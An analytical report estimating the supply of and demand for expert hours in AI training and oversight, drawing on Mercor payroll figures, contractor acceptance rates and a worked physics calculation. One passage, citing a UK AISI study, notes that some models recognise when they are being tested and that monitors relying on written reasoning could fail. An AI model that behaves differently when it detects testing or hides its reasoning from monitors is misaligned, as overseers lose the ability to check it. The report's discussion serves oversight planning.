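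An average of 5.2 hours a week is about a third of the hours listed in the posting for experts. It also limits how many contractors can be working full time. If one in ten worked 40 hours a week, the other nine would average 1.3 hours.

Mercor's payroll has since grown. In late November its home page listed payouts of more than $4 million a day, or $1.46 billion a year, but no matching number of active contractors. If there were still 30,000, each earned about $133 a day, which is the pay for an hour and a half of work at $90 an hour. If the number of contractors had doubled along with the payroll, hours per contractor would be the same as in May.

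The table repeats the calculation at three rates. The low rate of $60 is the median for coding work on 5 December 2026, based on 221 advertised rates from 16 platforms, according to AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026). The high rate of $150 is the most that Angelo found in Mercor's postings in January.

| Average pay per hour | Total hours a year at $2 million a day | Hours per contractor | Total hours a year at $4 million a day | Full-time years | Hours per contractor, assuming still 30,000 |
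|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | 12.2 million | 406 | 24.3 million | 12,200 | 811 |
| $90 | 8.1 million | 270 | 16.2 million | 8,100 | 541 |
| $150 | 4.9 million | 162 | 9.7 million | 4,900 | 324 |

The average rate is the weakest input. *Mercor Alternatives* (Cheng, 2026), written by a manager at a rival recruiting firm, describes what appears to be an earlier version of Mercor's home page, with an average rate of $113 an hour and payouts of more than $3.7 million a day. Those figures imply 12 million hours a year. Between the two versions, payouts rose by 8% but the implied hours rose by 36%, because the advertised average rate fell. Mercor may have taken on more low-paid work or changed how it calculates the average.

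The advertised rate may also differ from the average pay for an hour of work. If the $90 rate is an average over contracts, and people on lower rates work more hours, then the true average is below $90 and the payroll covers more hours than the table shows. Bonuses reduce the number of hours the payroll covers. Brazeal and Shimozawa mention bonuses that project leads enter by hand. Mercor's posting for experts also offers up to $560 for referring someone else, and any such fees in the payout total don't pay for expert time.

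The payroll figure is consistent with Mercor's revenue. Sacra estimates that contractors receive 60% to 70% of the company's gross revenue, so payouts of $730 million imply revenue of $1.04 billion to $1.22 billion. Brazeal and Shimozawa write that annualised revenue passed $1 billion earlier in 2026. This agreement supports the payroll figure only modestly, because Sacra probably relies on Mercor's own disclosures.

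### How many of these hours come from specialists

Mercor's total covers far more than expert oversight of science. Angelo found postings for sports journalists and soccer commentators, and one for bilingual workers that paid as little as $10 an hour. At the high end, Staton reports rates of up to $375 an hour for radiologists, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters advertising $400 for attorneys.

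$90 an hour is probably too low for experienced specialists. *LEAF* (Tan, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI models forecast events, paid 47 professionals an average of $140 an hour to audit 500 items. The auditors averaged 13.6 years of experience and included meteorologists, power engineers and financial analysts.

Specialists earn more per hour than the average participant, so their share of the hours is smaller than their share of the pay. Suppose they receive a third of Mercor's November payroll, an invented share, at $140 an hour. They would supply about 3.5 million hours a year, or 1,700 full-time years. That is 21% of the hours the whole payroll would buy at the average rate of $90. Those hours would have to cover law, medicine, finance and every science. Mercor's competitors also buy expert time, so its payroll covers only part of the market.

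### Tests and training

Mercor's pay rules show why paid hours exceed accepted hours. Mercor pays contractors for tasks, its webinars and approved meetings. It also pays for honest work of poor quality, though the contractor may lose the project. It withholds pay for spam, idle time and policy breaches. An hour of poor work therefore counts towards h even if the client rejects the result.

Some projects also pay candidates to complete an assessment. *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Mercor built APEX, a test of AI models on work in banking, consulting, law and medicine. Mercor interviewed candidates for 30 to 45 minutes, then paid the strongest to complete an assessment lasting one to two hours. The 137 experts who worked on APEX produced 500 cases, an average of between three and four each. If we assume that each case took six hours to write,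 a 90-minute assessment would take up 6% of each expert's paid time. If one paid candidate failed for every one who passed, assessments would take up 12% of all paid time.

Unpaid tests do not lower y, because y is a share of paid hours, but they still take up experts' time and may put some off applying. The problem is worse when each person does little work afterwards. *Xpertbench* required experts to pass an exam in their field and complete a trial task that a senior specialist reviewed, then accepted at most three tasks from each person. This limit made the benchmark more varied, but it meant that experts had to qualify for very little work.

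A strict test can also reduce the number of participants. For *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) recruited people with experience in filmmaking, motion design or similar work to correct AI-written descriptions of videos. More than 600 applied, and after six exams covering over 150 videos the project kept the top 3%, or about 18 people. If an analyst's w includes everyone who would apply, the calculation also needs the share who pass. It doesn't need that share if w is based on people who already hold second jobs, because an employer or client has already accepted them. The 3% would be a poor estimate of the share of people in a field who are competent, since the project ranked its applicants and took only the best.

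Those who passed had a month of paid training. Assuming 20 hours a week, the training took 80 hours, which is 40% of the first year's paid time for someone who works 200 paid hours a year and 4% for a full-time worker. The best trainees then moved on to writing corrections, and they began by studying experts' corrections to 100 model captions.

This makes y depend on h. A developer that hires many people for a few hours each will lose more time to training than one that hires fewer people for longer, even if everyone is equally good. The loss also shrinks if contractors return for a second year and don't need retraining. A chemist grading chemistry answers may need less preparation than a filmmaker learning more than 200 precise terms for camera work and cinematography.

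### Rejected work and repeated checks

Rejections are the hardest loss to estimate. APEX reviewers could approve a prompt, ask for changes or remove it, and they reviewed the grading rubric separately, but Bencheck and colleagues don't give the share rejected. A rate can't be calculated from *Xpertbench* either, because the paper describes a pool of "over 1,000" submissions and a final set of 1,346 tasks. Even recruiting firms may struggle to measure rejections. Brazeal and Shimozawa write that task statuses in Mercor's systems were vague and that the company needed one definition of a completed task.

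For *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), specialists checked claims in AI-written research reports. Each had published in the field and proposed the questions that the reports answered. The final set of 944 claims took more than 400 expert-hours, or about 25 minutes a claim. A quarter of the items were hidden checks with known answers, and specialists working alone got only 60.8% of them right.

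The project then had AI agents challenge the specialists' verdicts with evidence, and the specialists decided which challenges to accept. After three rounds with increasingly capable agents, accuracy on the hidden checks was 90.9%.

On the hidden checks, y was about 0.6 in the first round and 0.9 at the end. Most of these checks contained errors that the researchers had planted, so specialists may have done better or worse on ordinary claims. The first round used 65.5% of all expert time on the test portion of the data, so the three later rounds raised the total by 53%. Correct answers rose by 50%, so the hours needed per correct answer hardly changed, but the share of wrong answers in the developer's final set fell from two in five to about one in eleven.

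Cen and colleagues also found that it was worth paying a reviewer to check every correction. A model trained on the reviewed corrections identified the better of two captions 89.8% of the time, compared with 73.1% for a model trained on the corrections before review.

Hours spent on planned reviews and second opinions are therefore better counted as demand, since they are part of what a task requires. If three physicists must each grade the same answer and the developer uses all three grades, all three have done accepted work. The values of y suggested here follow this rule, so they allow only for tests, training, meetings and work that the developer discards.

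### Why managing experts can be harder than finding them

For a 2026 article published by the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at companies that build training tasks, the graded problems developers use in reinforcement learning. The founder of one task-building company said that "finding the experts isn't that hard", but that managing them and controlling quality is. A researcher at a smaller AI developer had trouble finding people to supervise contractors. Another founder said their company could not earn more because producing more tasks at the required quality was so difficult.

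If they are right, y will tend to fall when a project grows quickly. For example, suppose 100 contractors produce 1,000 tasks a week, and the project's reviewers can check 800. If the developer uses only checked work, at most 80% of the contractors' output is usable. Hiring another 100 contractors without more reviewers would cut that limit to 40%, and the developer would pay for twice as many hours but get no more usable tasks. Good reviewers are usually specialists too, so some of the people a developer recruits have to supervise.

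The researcher also worried that contractors might use language models to do the work. An answer copied from a model could pass a quality check, and the hour would count as accepted even though no expert had judged anything. Mercor's time-tracking software takes periodic screenshots, which may catch some of this, but a screenshot can't show whether someone has thought carefully about an answer. Accepted hours can therefore overstate how much human judgement a developer receives.

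These interviews are limited evidence. The companies mostly build tasks in coding and office work, for which there are millions of possible contractors. A developer that needs 50 specialists in one branch of physics might find recruitment the harder part. Experts who are easy to find at today's demand could also become scarce if several developers wanted ten times as many hours.

### Low, middle and high values

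For specialists who keep a full-time job, reasonable assumptions for h are 100, 200 and 500 hours a year. The low value is one ten-week project at 10 hours a week. The middle value is below the 270 hours implied by Mercor's May payroll because that payroll includes people with no other job, who can work more hours. The high value is close to the 541 hours that the November payroll implies if the number of contractors has not grown. It is also near Stanford's consulting limit, and would mean a 64-hour week for someone with a 54-hour job.

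The next table calculates y for a participant who sells 200 hours in the first year. All the losses are assumptions. The low case includes the 80 hours of training estimated for the captioning project, and the middle case includes a full working week for tests, training and meetings.

| | Hours on tests, training and meetings | Share of remaining work discarded | Accepted hours out of 200 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
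| Low | 80 | 35% | 78 | 0.4 |
| Middle | 40 | 25% | 120 | 0.6 |
| High | 10 | 15% | 162 | 0.8 |

These values of y should not be combined with every value of h. A participant who sells 500 hours has a y of 0.69 with the middle losses. With the low case's losses, one who sells 100 hours spends 80 of them on preparation and delivers only 13 accepted hours, a y of 0.13. A sensible developer would soon shorten the training or require a larger commitment, which may be one reason some postings set minimum hours.

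In the middle case, 1,700 chemists are each paid for 200 hours, or 340,000 hours in total. At a y of 0.6, those yield 204,000 accepted hours, or about 102 full-time years. At $90 a paid hour, each accepted hour costs $150 before the recruiting firm's charge.

### Full-time hiring compared with side work

A developer can also hire specialists full time. With the same y, one person working 2,000 hours a year supplies as many hours as ten people who each work 200. The real ratio is probably higher, because a full-time specialist needs training only once. The table applies the assumed losses to both kinds of worker, assuming for simplicity that full-time staff spend no more hours on tests, training and meetings.

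| Losses | Accepted hours from one side worker | Accepted hours from one full-time specialist | Side workers needed to match one full-time specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low case for y | 78 | 1,248 | 16 |
| Middle case | 120 | 1,470 | 12 |
| High case for y | 162 | 1,692 | 10 |

Full-time staff also take holidays. With the 1,776.5 productive hours in the Social Security Administration's example, the middle ratio falls from 12 to 11.

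In the middle case, a developer would need about 139 full-time chemists to match all 1,700 side workers. That is 0.4% of the 33,150 people with chemistry doctorates who work as physical scientists. Full-time hiring also avoids most of the obstacles that reduce p. A new employee has no other employer to ask for permission, and the developer can petition for a visa for a foreign specialist who could not legally take side work.

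Hiring full-time specialists may also be cheaper. If contractors receive about 65% of what the client pays, an hour that pays the contractor $90 costs the client about $138, and an accepted hour costs about $231 at a y of 0.6. A full-time specialist who costs $260,000 a year in salary and benefits, an invented figure, would supply accepted hours at about $177 each. Hiring would be cheaper only if the developer had enough suitable work to fill more than roughly three-quarters of that person's time. Barber and Denain report that developers have been doing substantially more of this work themselves, partly to avoid paying a supplier's margin and partly to keep their training priorities secret.

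The narrower the subject, the harder it is to give a specialist a full year of work. A developer that needs 100 hours of advice on each of 15 branches of chemistry can get it from 15 professors, but one full-time chemist is unlikely to know all those branches well. Full-time staff may also fall behind current research once they leave the laboratory. Hiring them takes their working time away from science or teaching, while people who do side work keep their main jobs.

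Short full-time contracts fall between the two. A 13-week contract at 40 hours a week supplies 520 paid hours, more than two and a half times the middle value of h, and spreads the training cost over more hours. But few people with a permanent job can accept one. The most likely candidates are specialists between jobs and academics whose universities do not pay them over the summer, so a developer that relies on these contracts draws on a much smaller group than the 1,700.

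## Estimating how many expert hours frontier models need

Nobody appears to have published a projection of how many expert hours frontier models will need. An analyst can make a rough one from what developers spend on training data, how many training tasks they use, or how many outputs people review once a model is in use. All three methods depend on numbers that developers keep private, so estimates for one large developer range from under a million to tens of millions of hours a year.

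### The closest published figure

Ansari, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *No Last Mile*, estimate a share of labour instead of a number of hours. In their model of the economy, some people produce ordinary goods and services while others write rubrics, audit AI output and correct its mistakes. The second group's work builds up a stock of AI capability, which loses part of its value each year as tasks, standards and software change. In the long run, the share of all labour that goes into this work is

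s = γδ / (γδ + (1 − α)(r + δ))

Here δ is the fraction of the capability stock that becomes outdated each year, γ is the percentage gain in productivity from 1% more capability, α is capital's share in production, and r is the discount rate. The midpoints of the ranges Ansari and colleagues chose (δ = 0.165, γ = 0.05, α = 0.365 and r = 0.04) give 6.0%. When they drew values at random from those ranges 200,000 times, the average was 5.85%, and 95% of the results fell between 2.6% and 9.3%.

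Applied to the 25.1 million US workers with advanced degrees, the average would mean 2.9 billion hours a year, or about 1.5 million full-time years. But the model covers every company that uses AI, so this figure is not an estimate of what frontier developers need. The average also depends heavily on γ, which nobody has measured. It is 2.5% if γ is 0.02 and 9.2% if γ is 0.08. Ansari and colleagues include micro1's chief executive and its chief economist.

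### From spending

In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in the following year on training environments, which are simulated workplaces where models attempt training tasks. Assuming half of $1 billion went to experts at $100 an hour, it would pay for 5 million hours, or 2,500 years of full-time work. The table shows how the estimate changes with these two assumptions.

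| Share of $1 billion that reaches experts | At $100 an hour | At $170 an hour | At $400 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0 million hours | 1.2 million | 0.5 million |
| 50% | 5.0 million | 2.9 million | 1.3 million |
| 67% | 6.7 million | 3.9 million | 1.7 million |

The $400 is the attorneys' rate mentioned earlier, and the $170 is a rate PYMNTS found recruiters advertising for another specialism. The 67% is roughly the share of revenue that Mercor pays its contractors. It is probably too high for training environments, because much of the money spent on them goes to software engineers. Barber and Denain report prices of about $20,000 for a replica of a website and around $300,000 for a good replica of a complex product such as Slack.

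Figures for 2026 suggest that total spending is well above $1 billion. Mercor's revenue reached $614 million in the first half of the year, and its June revenue was equivalent to $2 billion a year (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information). About 91% of the half-year revenue came from companies that develop AI models. If that share held in June and contractors received two-thirds of the developers' payments, the developers were paying for about 12 million hours a year at $100 an hour. Non-specialists work many of those hours. If, as assumed earlier, specialists receive a third of the pay at $140 an hour, they would supply 2.9 million of the hours.

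Other suppliers and buyers would add to this. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) summarises a Forbes report that the six largest Chinese AI companies spend about $500 million a year with US data-labelling firms. Two entrepreneurs told Forbes they had heard the figure from executives at Tencent and ByteDance, so it is third-hand.

Estimating expert hours from developers' combined spending can count the same hours several times, because a supplier can sell one task to several developers. Barber and Denain found that exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as shared access. If five developers each pay $400 for a task that took an expert eight hours, they spend a total of $2,000 on the same eight hours of work.

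Subcontractors can also take some of the money before it reaches an expert. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) describes a Chinese order worth 5 million yuan that passed through so many subcontractors that the people at the end of the chain received 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. Suppliers labelled the first 5% of the data carefully and padded out the rest. An analyst who divided the order's value by a specialist's hourly rate would overestimate the expert hours worked by thousands.

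Revenue can also grow faster than hours. Mercor expects its revenue to reach an annual rate of $2.8 billion by the end of 2026 and its gross margin to rise from 33% to 46% next year. Contractors would receive $1.9 billion if they were paid two-thirds of that revenue, but a 46% margin would leave at most $1.5 billion for them.

### Expert pay compared with computing costs

Budgets may not limit demand for long, because developers spend far more on computing than on experts. Zhu and Kang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* seems to contradict this, estimating that data labelling cost about 3.1 times as much as computing in 2024. But it compares the revenue of the main labelling companies with the cost of the final training runs of six leading models. The computing figure leaves out experiments, earlier research and data centre construction, while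 the labelling figure includes revenue that may be unrelated to those models.

Total computing budgets give a very different ratio. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. The $1 billion Anthropic reportedly discussed for training environments would be 2.5% of that. If Anthropic raised the amount to $4 billion and half of it went to experts at $100 an hour, that half would pay for 20 million hours. A developer that thought a lack of expert judgement was holding back its models could therefore multiply its demand within a year, faster than universities could train new specialists.

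### From training tasks

Barber and Denain's interviews give the best public evidence on what a training task costs. They interviewed 18 people, nine on calls and nine in writing, and four others checked the findings. Several of the 18 said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000. One founder had mostly seen prices in that range and considered $20,000 possible but rare, and a researcher at a smaller AI developer confirmed the range. The interviewees worked mostly on coding and office tasks, so prices in medicine or physics may differ.

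At $100 an hour, those prices would pay for 2 to 20 hours of expert labour per task, but the true figure must be lower because the price also covers software, quality control and the supplier's profit. AfterQuery, which sells expert data, says such data takes a person 8 hours to produce, which is within this range. Prices in China are similar or a little lower. Huxiu reports prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for an item based on real users' behaviour and about 10,000 yuan ($1,500) for a complex piece of work that involves several software tools.

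Calculating total hours from hours per task requires the number of tasks, which developers don't publish. Estimating that number by dividing spending by the price per task doesn't help, because the price cancels out. At $200 a task, $1 billion buys 5 million tasks of at most 2 hours each. At $2,000 a task, it buys 500,000 tasks of at most 20 hours each. The total is at most 10 million hours in both cases. The task method adds information only if the number of tasks comes from a separate source.

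The training of a single model offers one possible estimate. Mercor says its specialists prepared 1,928 tasks for further training of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. EconoTimes reports that the model's first-attempt success rate on a separate 480-task test rose from 16% to 27%. At 2 to 20 hours each, the training tasks took at most 3,900 to 39,000 hours, or 2 to 19 full-time years. A fairly small group of experts can therefore improve a model noticeably in one area, though a frontier developer trains on many areas at once.

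Zhu and Kang use a much larger number, about 140,000 training samples for MiniMax-M1, another Chinese model. At their assumed price of $100 a sample, human labelling would have cost $14 million, 28 times the $500,000 spent on computing. At $100 an hour, $14 million would pay for 140,000 hours. But their price assumes a person labelled every sample, and MiniMax does not give its labelling costs, so the real number of hours could be far lower.

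Computing budgets give a rough upper limit on expert hours. Barber and Denain cite an estimate from Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks, that developers spend around $2,400 on computing for each task during reinforcement learning. They also cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. If a tenth of that (an invented share) went into training on new tasks, OpenAI could use about 790,000 tasks. Experts would work 4 million hours at an assumed 5 hours per task, or nearly 16 million at 20 hours. These totals are too high if computing spending per task has risen since Mechanize's estimate, or if AI wrote most of the tasks.

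### From reviews of models in use

After a developer releases a model, the expert hours needed to check its work equal the number of outputs times the review rate times the time per review. The review rate is the fraction of outputs that a human expert examines. The table uses assumed values of a billion outputs a day per model and 10 minutes per review.

| Review rate | Outputs reviewed a day | Hours a year | Full-time years |
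|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.6 million | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 6.1 million | 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 61 million | 30,000 |
| every output | 1 billion | 61 billion | 30 million |

The time per review is as uncertain as the rate. Ten minutes is enough to check a short answer, but a GDPval grader needed over an hour to compare two versions of a professional's work. At an hour per review, every figure in the table is six times as large. If two experts must review each output independently, those hours double.

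By these numbers, oversight is often limited by expert time rather than ability. A good engineer could probably understand any one of the billion outputs given enough time. The developer has to decide how much expert time each judgement is worth, and mistakes that take longer than that to find will go unnoticed, even if an expert could have found them.

The review rate is also a poor guide to how many serious errors people will find. Suppose one output in a million is dangerous, or 1,000 a day. Reviewing 1 in 100,000 at random would find one of them about every 100 days, even if reviewers recognised every dangerous output they saw. Now suppose an AI monitor selects the 10,000 outputs to review and includes half of the dangerous ones. Reviewers would find 500 a day for the same 0.6 million hours a year. A developer that can't afford more experts might therefore find many more dangerous outputs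 by improving its monitor than by raising its review rate.

Much of this review will never create demand for side work. When a lawyer checks a contract that a model drafted for a client, the law firm pays for the time as part of the lawyer's normal job. The analyst should compare the supply of side work only with the review that developers buy from outside, and the amount they buy is unknown.

### What companies do when output outgrows reviewers

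Software companies already have this problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to code) from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times.

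The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from about 39% to 21%, while about half still received an approval without comment.

Total human review still grew because there were 3.1 times as many pull requests. People reviewed 68% of them, about 2.4 times as many as before, and commented on about 1.7 times as many. Keeping the comment rate at its earlier 39% would have required comments on nearly twice as many pull requests as the reviewers managed. Demand for expert time can therefore grow even as the review rate falls.

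It is harder to say whether the company needed those missing reviews. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, and AI-written changes were no more likely to lead quickly to a bug fix. If those measures capture quality, some of the earlier reviewing was wasted. The researchers warn that the measures miss security flaws, outages and code that is difficult to maintain, and that the company was unusually well prepared for AI.

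Open-source projects show a similar decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted pull requests per quarter in public projects related to AI research. For people who run fleets of AI agents, the share of their changes that another person formally reviewed fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. The review rate for all AI-written changes was typically 8 percentage points lower than for other changes. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors equally, so review rates may depend more on who runs the AI than on whether AI wrote the code.

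An estimate based on what organisations do will be lower than one based on a fixed safety standard. If a regulator required human review of 1 in 1,000 outputs, demand would be 61 million hours regardless of how much review companies would choose to pay for. An analyst should state whether an estimate is based on current practice or a fixed standard.

### How much time AI assistance saves

AI can reduce expert time by choosing what people look at, as in the monitoring example, or by making each judgement faster. Evidence for the second is mixed. In He and colleagues' data, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance than other pull requests by the same developer in the same month, after adjusting for size. By then, AI tools were reviewing most of the code. The study measured elapsed time, so part of the 20% may be time spent waiting for a busy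 reviewer.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), based on a survey and interviews, tested whether developers who use AI for review have less trouble with the volume of code. The results did not support the idea that AI review removes the problem. The interviews suggest that teams may adopt AI review because they already have too much code to check, which would make developers who use it look overloaded even if it helps them.

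In the fact-checking project described earlier, help from AI agents made specialists more accurate but hardly changed the hours per correct answer. Other developers may also use AI to improve the work instead of saving time. If AI cuts the time per review from 10 minutes to 5, a developer can review the same number of outputs in half the hours, or twice as many in the same hours. Faster reviews therefore may not lower the demand for expert hours.

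Automated proof checking can save much more time. A mathematician can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program then verifies that each step follows from the ones before it. A human reviewer no longer has to read the steps but must still confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. If refereeing a long proof takes 40 hours and checking the statement takes 2 (both figures are invented), the program saves 95% of the expert's time. The saving is smaller if a person has to translate the proof into Lean, but AI can increasingly do the translation.

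This may already affect demand. One of the people Barber and Denain interviewed thought that demand for mathematics tasks might be shrinking, though another gave a different reason for the decline, saying that skills learned from these tasks carry over poorly to other work. The method works for mathematics and for software with a precise specification, but no program can prove that a chemist chose a sensible experiment or that a doctor weighed conflicting symptoms well.

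Savings from automated monitoring could also shrink. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, identifies more than 20 ways in which current oversight methods could get worse. Many monitors read a model's written reasoning, which would be unavailable if future models reasoned only in their internal states. Some models already recognise when someone is testing them. If monitors became less reliable, developers would need more expert hours to keep the same level of safety.

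### Whether the work needs specialists

Esposito and Zhang argue that only a small group of top experts can write the hardest test questions. A question separates two models only if its difficulty is close to the limit of what they can do, since both will answer an easy question correctly and both will fail an impossible one. As models improve, the useful questions become harder, and writing them requires a rarer kind of expert who understands the field, knows how models fail and can design a fair test. They estimate that this group makes up about 1% of a profession and argue that 10,000 weaker evaluators could not replace 100 of the best.

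The 1% comes from theory rather than a count of people. Taken literally, it would make a shortage very likely. About 330 of the 33,150 chemists from the earlier example would qualify. If 5% of those 330 each did 200 hours of side work a year, they would supply about 3,300 hours, but writing 500 test questions at 10 hours each would take 5,000.

But most oversight is not writing the hardest test questions, and Esposito and Zhang accept that headcount matters more for routine labelling. Much of that work may depend on sound general judgement rather than on knowing more than the model. A careful reader with no chemistry degree can often see that an answer doesn't address the question or contradicts itself. Models can also transfer what they learn from one field to another, so a developer might improve a model's chemistry without hiring many chemists. As AI gets better at writing tasks and grading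 answers, developers can automate more of the ordinary expert work.

Some evidence supports each position. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought a very heavy user of AI coding tools could be better than an AI researcher at finding the limits of what models can do. A founder said making good tasks depends more on domain knowledge and prompt-writing skill than on machine-learning skills. The higher pay for difficult tasks on micro1's platform fits Esposito and Zhang's view but does not show how many hours buyers need from the scarcest experts.

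These positions conflict less than they appear to, because one is mainly about the hardest questions and the other about most of the labelling. A developer could have more than enough graders and still be unable to find someone to write a question that its newest model gets wrong. It therefore makes sense to estimate the hours for the hardest work separately, even if they are only a few per cent of the total.

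### Whether demand will last

People who sell expert work expect demand to grow. Foody (2026), Mercor's chief executive, writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models become more capable. Foody was announcing a $750 million investment in Mercor. Ansari (2026), in *Human data will be a $1 trillion/year market*, predicts that the share of human working time spent on data for AI will rise from under 1% to about 5%. Ansari gets that figure by assuming, without data, that a quarter of working time is "actual work" and that people do a fifth of it in a form AI can learn from.

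In the *No Last Mile* model, demand can never fall to zero as long as capability becomes outdated, because only human labour can replace the lost capability. That result would no longer follow if AI systems could write new rubrics and correct outdated ones, and whether they can is the main question in the dispute.

Demand for expert time may also continue because rapidly improving models soon need new training tasks. Barber and Denain found that a task is useful only while the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, because otherwise all attempts receive the same score and the model learns nothing. People they interviewed wanted a success rate of at least 2% to 3%, and one suggested discarding a task once the rate reached about 70%. People may not have to write the replacements, but an expert may have to confirm that a task no model can solve has a solution.

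Some buyers are confident enough to hire permanent staff. Huxiu reports that Handshake AI employs about 800 experts full time. At 2,000 hours each, they supply 1.6 million paid hours a year, the same number as 8,000 people working 200 hours each on the side.

Other evidence suggests weaker or less stable demand. Built In found that some contractors get little work after they join a platform, though this could also happen if firms recruit more people than they need. Huxiu reports that Chinese buyers now test whether each supplier's data improves their models and permanently drop suppliers whose data is poor. Mercor expects the share of its revenue that comes from AI model developers to fall from 91% to less than a third by 2030. It plans to sell more to start-ups and large businesses, so total demand for experts could grow even if frontier developers bought less.

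Demand for expert hours seems more likely to rise than fall over the next year or two, because spending is growing quickly and expert pay is a small part of developers' costs. After that, demand depends mostly on how fast AI takes over the writing and grading of tasks. Forecasts from companies that sell expert work are weak evidence of how fast that will happen.

### Low, middle and high values

The table gives annual demand from one large developer across all fields. Every value depends on assumptions.

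| Method | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending (paid hours) | 1.2 million: $1 billion, 20% to experts, $170 an hour | 5 million: $1 billion, 50% to experts, $100 an hour | 20 million: $4 billion, 50% to experts, $100 an hour |
| Training tasks (paid hours) | 0.2 million: 100,000 tasks, 2 hours each | 4 million: 790,000 tasks, 5 hours each | 16 million: 790,000 tasks, 20 hours each |
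| Review of models in use (accepted hours) | 0.6 million: 1 in 100,000 outputs | 6 million: 1 in 10,000 outputs | 61 million: 1 in 1,000 outputs |

The middle values are close to one another, but other equally reasonable choices would have separated them, so their closeness is not evidence that they are right. The first two rows measure the same training work in different ways, so an analyst should use one of them rather than add them together. Reviewing models in use is additional work.

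The estimates also use different units. Those based on spending and task prices include hours that developers later reject, while the review estimate counts only the time that useful reviews take. If buyers accept 60% of paid hours, the middle value, 5 million paid hours become 3 million accepted hours. Adding 6 million for review gives 9 million. If a third of those hours require specialists, which is also an assumption, one developer would need 3 million accepted specialist hours a year, or 1,500 full-time years. If the share is a tenth, it would need 0.9 million, so the dispute over how much work requires specialists changes the result about as much as the choice between the low and middle spending estimates.

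## A full calculation for physics, compared with demand

Under middle assumptions, US residents with physics doctorates could supply about 129,000 accepted hours a year through side work, equivalent to about 65 people working full time. That is slightly more than one large developer might need to train its models in physics, but it would fall far short if the need were ten times larger. The range around the estimate is wide, mostly because it is unclear how many physicists would take the work.

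### A first calculation with round values

In 2023, 50,050 US residents had a doctorate in physics, according to NCSES. Of these, 43,050 were employed, 5,800 were retired, 550 were unemployed, and 600 were neither working nor looking for work. The share who are working, e, is therefore 0.86.

The other values in this first calculation are round assumptions. Suppose half of the employed physicists are still active in the field (f = 0.5), 80% of those may take side work (p = 0.8), and 10% of the permitted group do so (w = 0.1). About 1,700 people would take part. If each sells 200 hours a year and buyers keep 70% of the hours:

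50,050 × 0.86 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 200 × 0.7 ≈ 241,000 accepted hours a year

This equals 120 full-time years, or 0.24% of the 100 million hours that would result from counting every doctorate holder as a full-time worker.

### Low, middle and high values for physics

Occupation data give a range for f. Of the 43,050 employed physics doctorate holders, NCSES counts 17,700 (41%) who work as physical scientists and 27,800 (65%) who work in any science occupation. The larger group includes 5,500 computer and information scientists and 2,600 mathematical scientists, some of whom could still grade a physics answer well. Setting f to 0.5, between these two shares, leaves about 21,500 people. Counting people by occupation, whatever their degree field, gives a similar number. NCSES reports 14,650 employed physicists and astronomers with doctorates and 9,350 college physics teachers, or 24,000 in all,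 though some of them trained in another subject.

The value of 0.8 for p looks too high, because physicists work for companies more often than the earlier estimate of p assumed. According to NCSES, educational institutions employ 14,500 physicists (34%), business 24,450 (57%) and government 4,100 (just under 10%). Using the middle estimates suggested earlier for the permitted share (0.90 at universities and 0.50 elsewhere, less 5% for visas), p is 0.60. The figure for active physicists may be somewhat higher, since people who have left physics probably work for companies more often than those who stayed.

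Multiplying 0.60 by the middle participation rate of 0.08 gives 4.8%, close to the 5% suggested for specialists in general, so the table uses the general values for the product of p and w.

| Step | Round values | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employed physics doctorate holders | 43,050 | 43,050 | 43,050 | 43,050 |
| Share still active (f) | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Active physicists | 21,525 | 17,700 | 21,525 | 27,800 |
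| Share of them who take part (p × w) | 8% | 1% | 5% | 16% |
| Participants | 1,722 | 177 | 1,076 | 4,448 |
| Paid hours each (h) | 200 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
| Total paid hours | 344,400 | 17,700 | 215,250 | 2,224,000 |
| Share accepted (y) | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Accepted hours | 241,000 | 7,100 | 129,000 | 1,779,000 |
| Full-time years | 120 | 4 | 65 | 890 |

The number of employed people and the low and high counts of active physicists are survey estimates. The values for participation, hours and acceptance are assumptions.

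Physics job postings are consistent with an h of 100 to 200 for people who join one or two projects a year. Mercor's *Physics Research Expert* lists about 10 hours a week. Mercor's *Physics PhD* lists a minimum of 10 hours a week and a maximum of 40, depending on the quality of the work. Another Mercor physics posting lists 15 to 20 hours a week for at least one to two months, a total of 65 to 175 hours.

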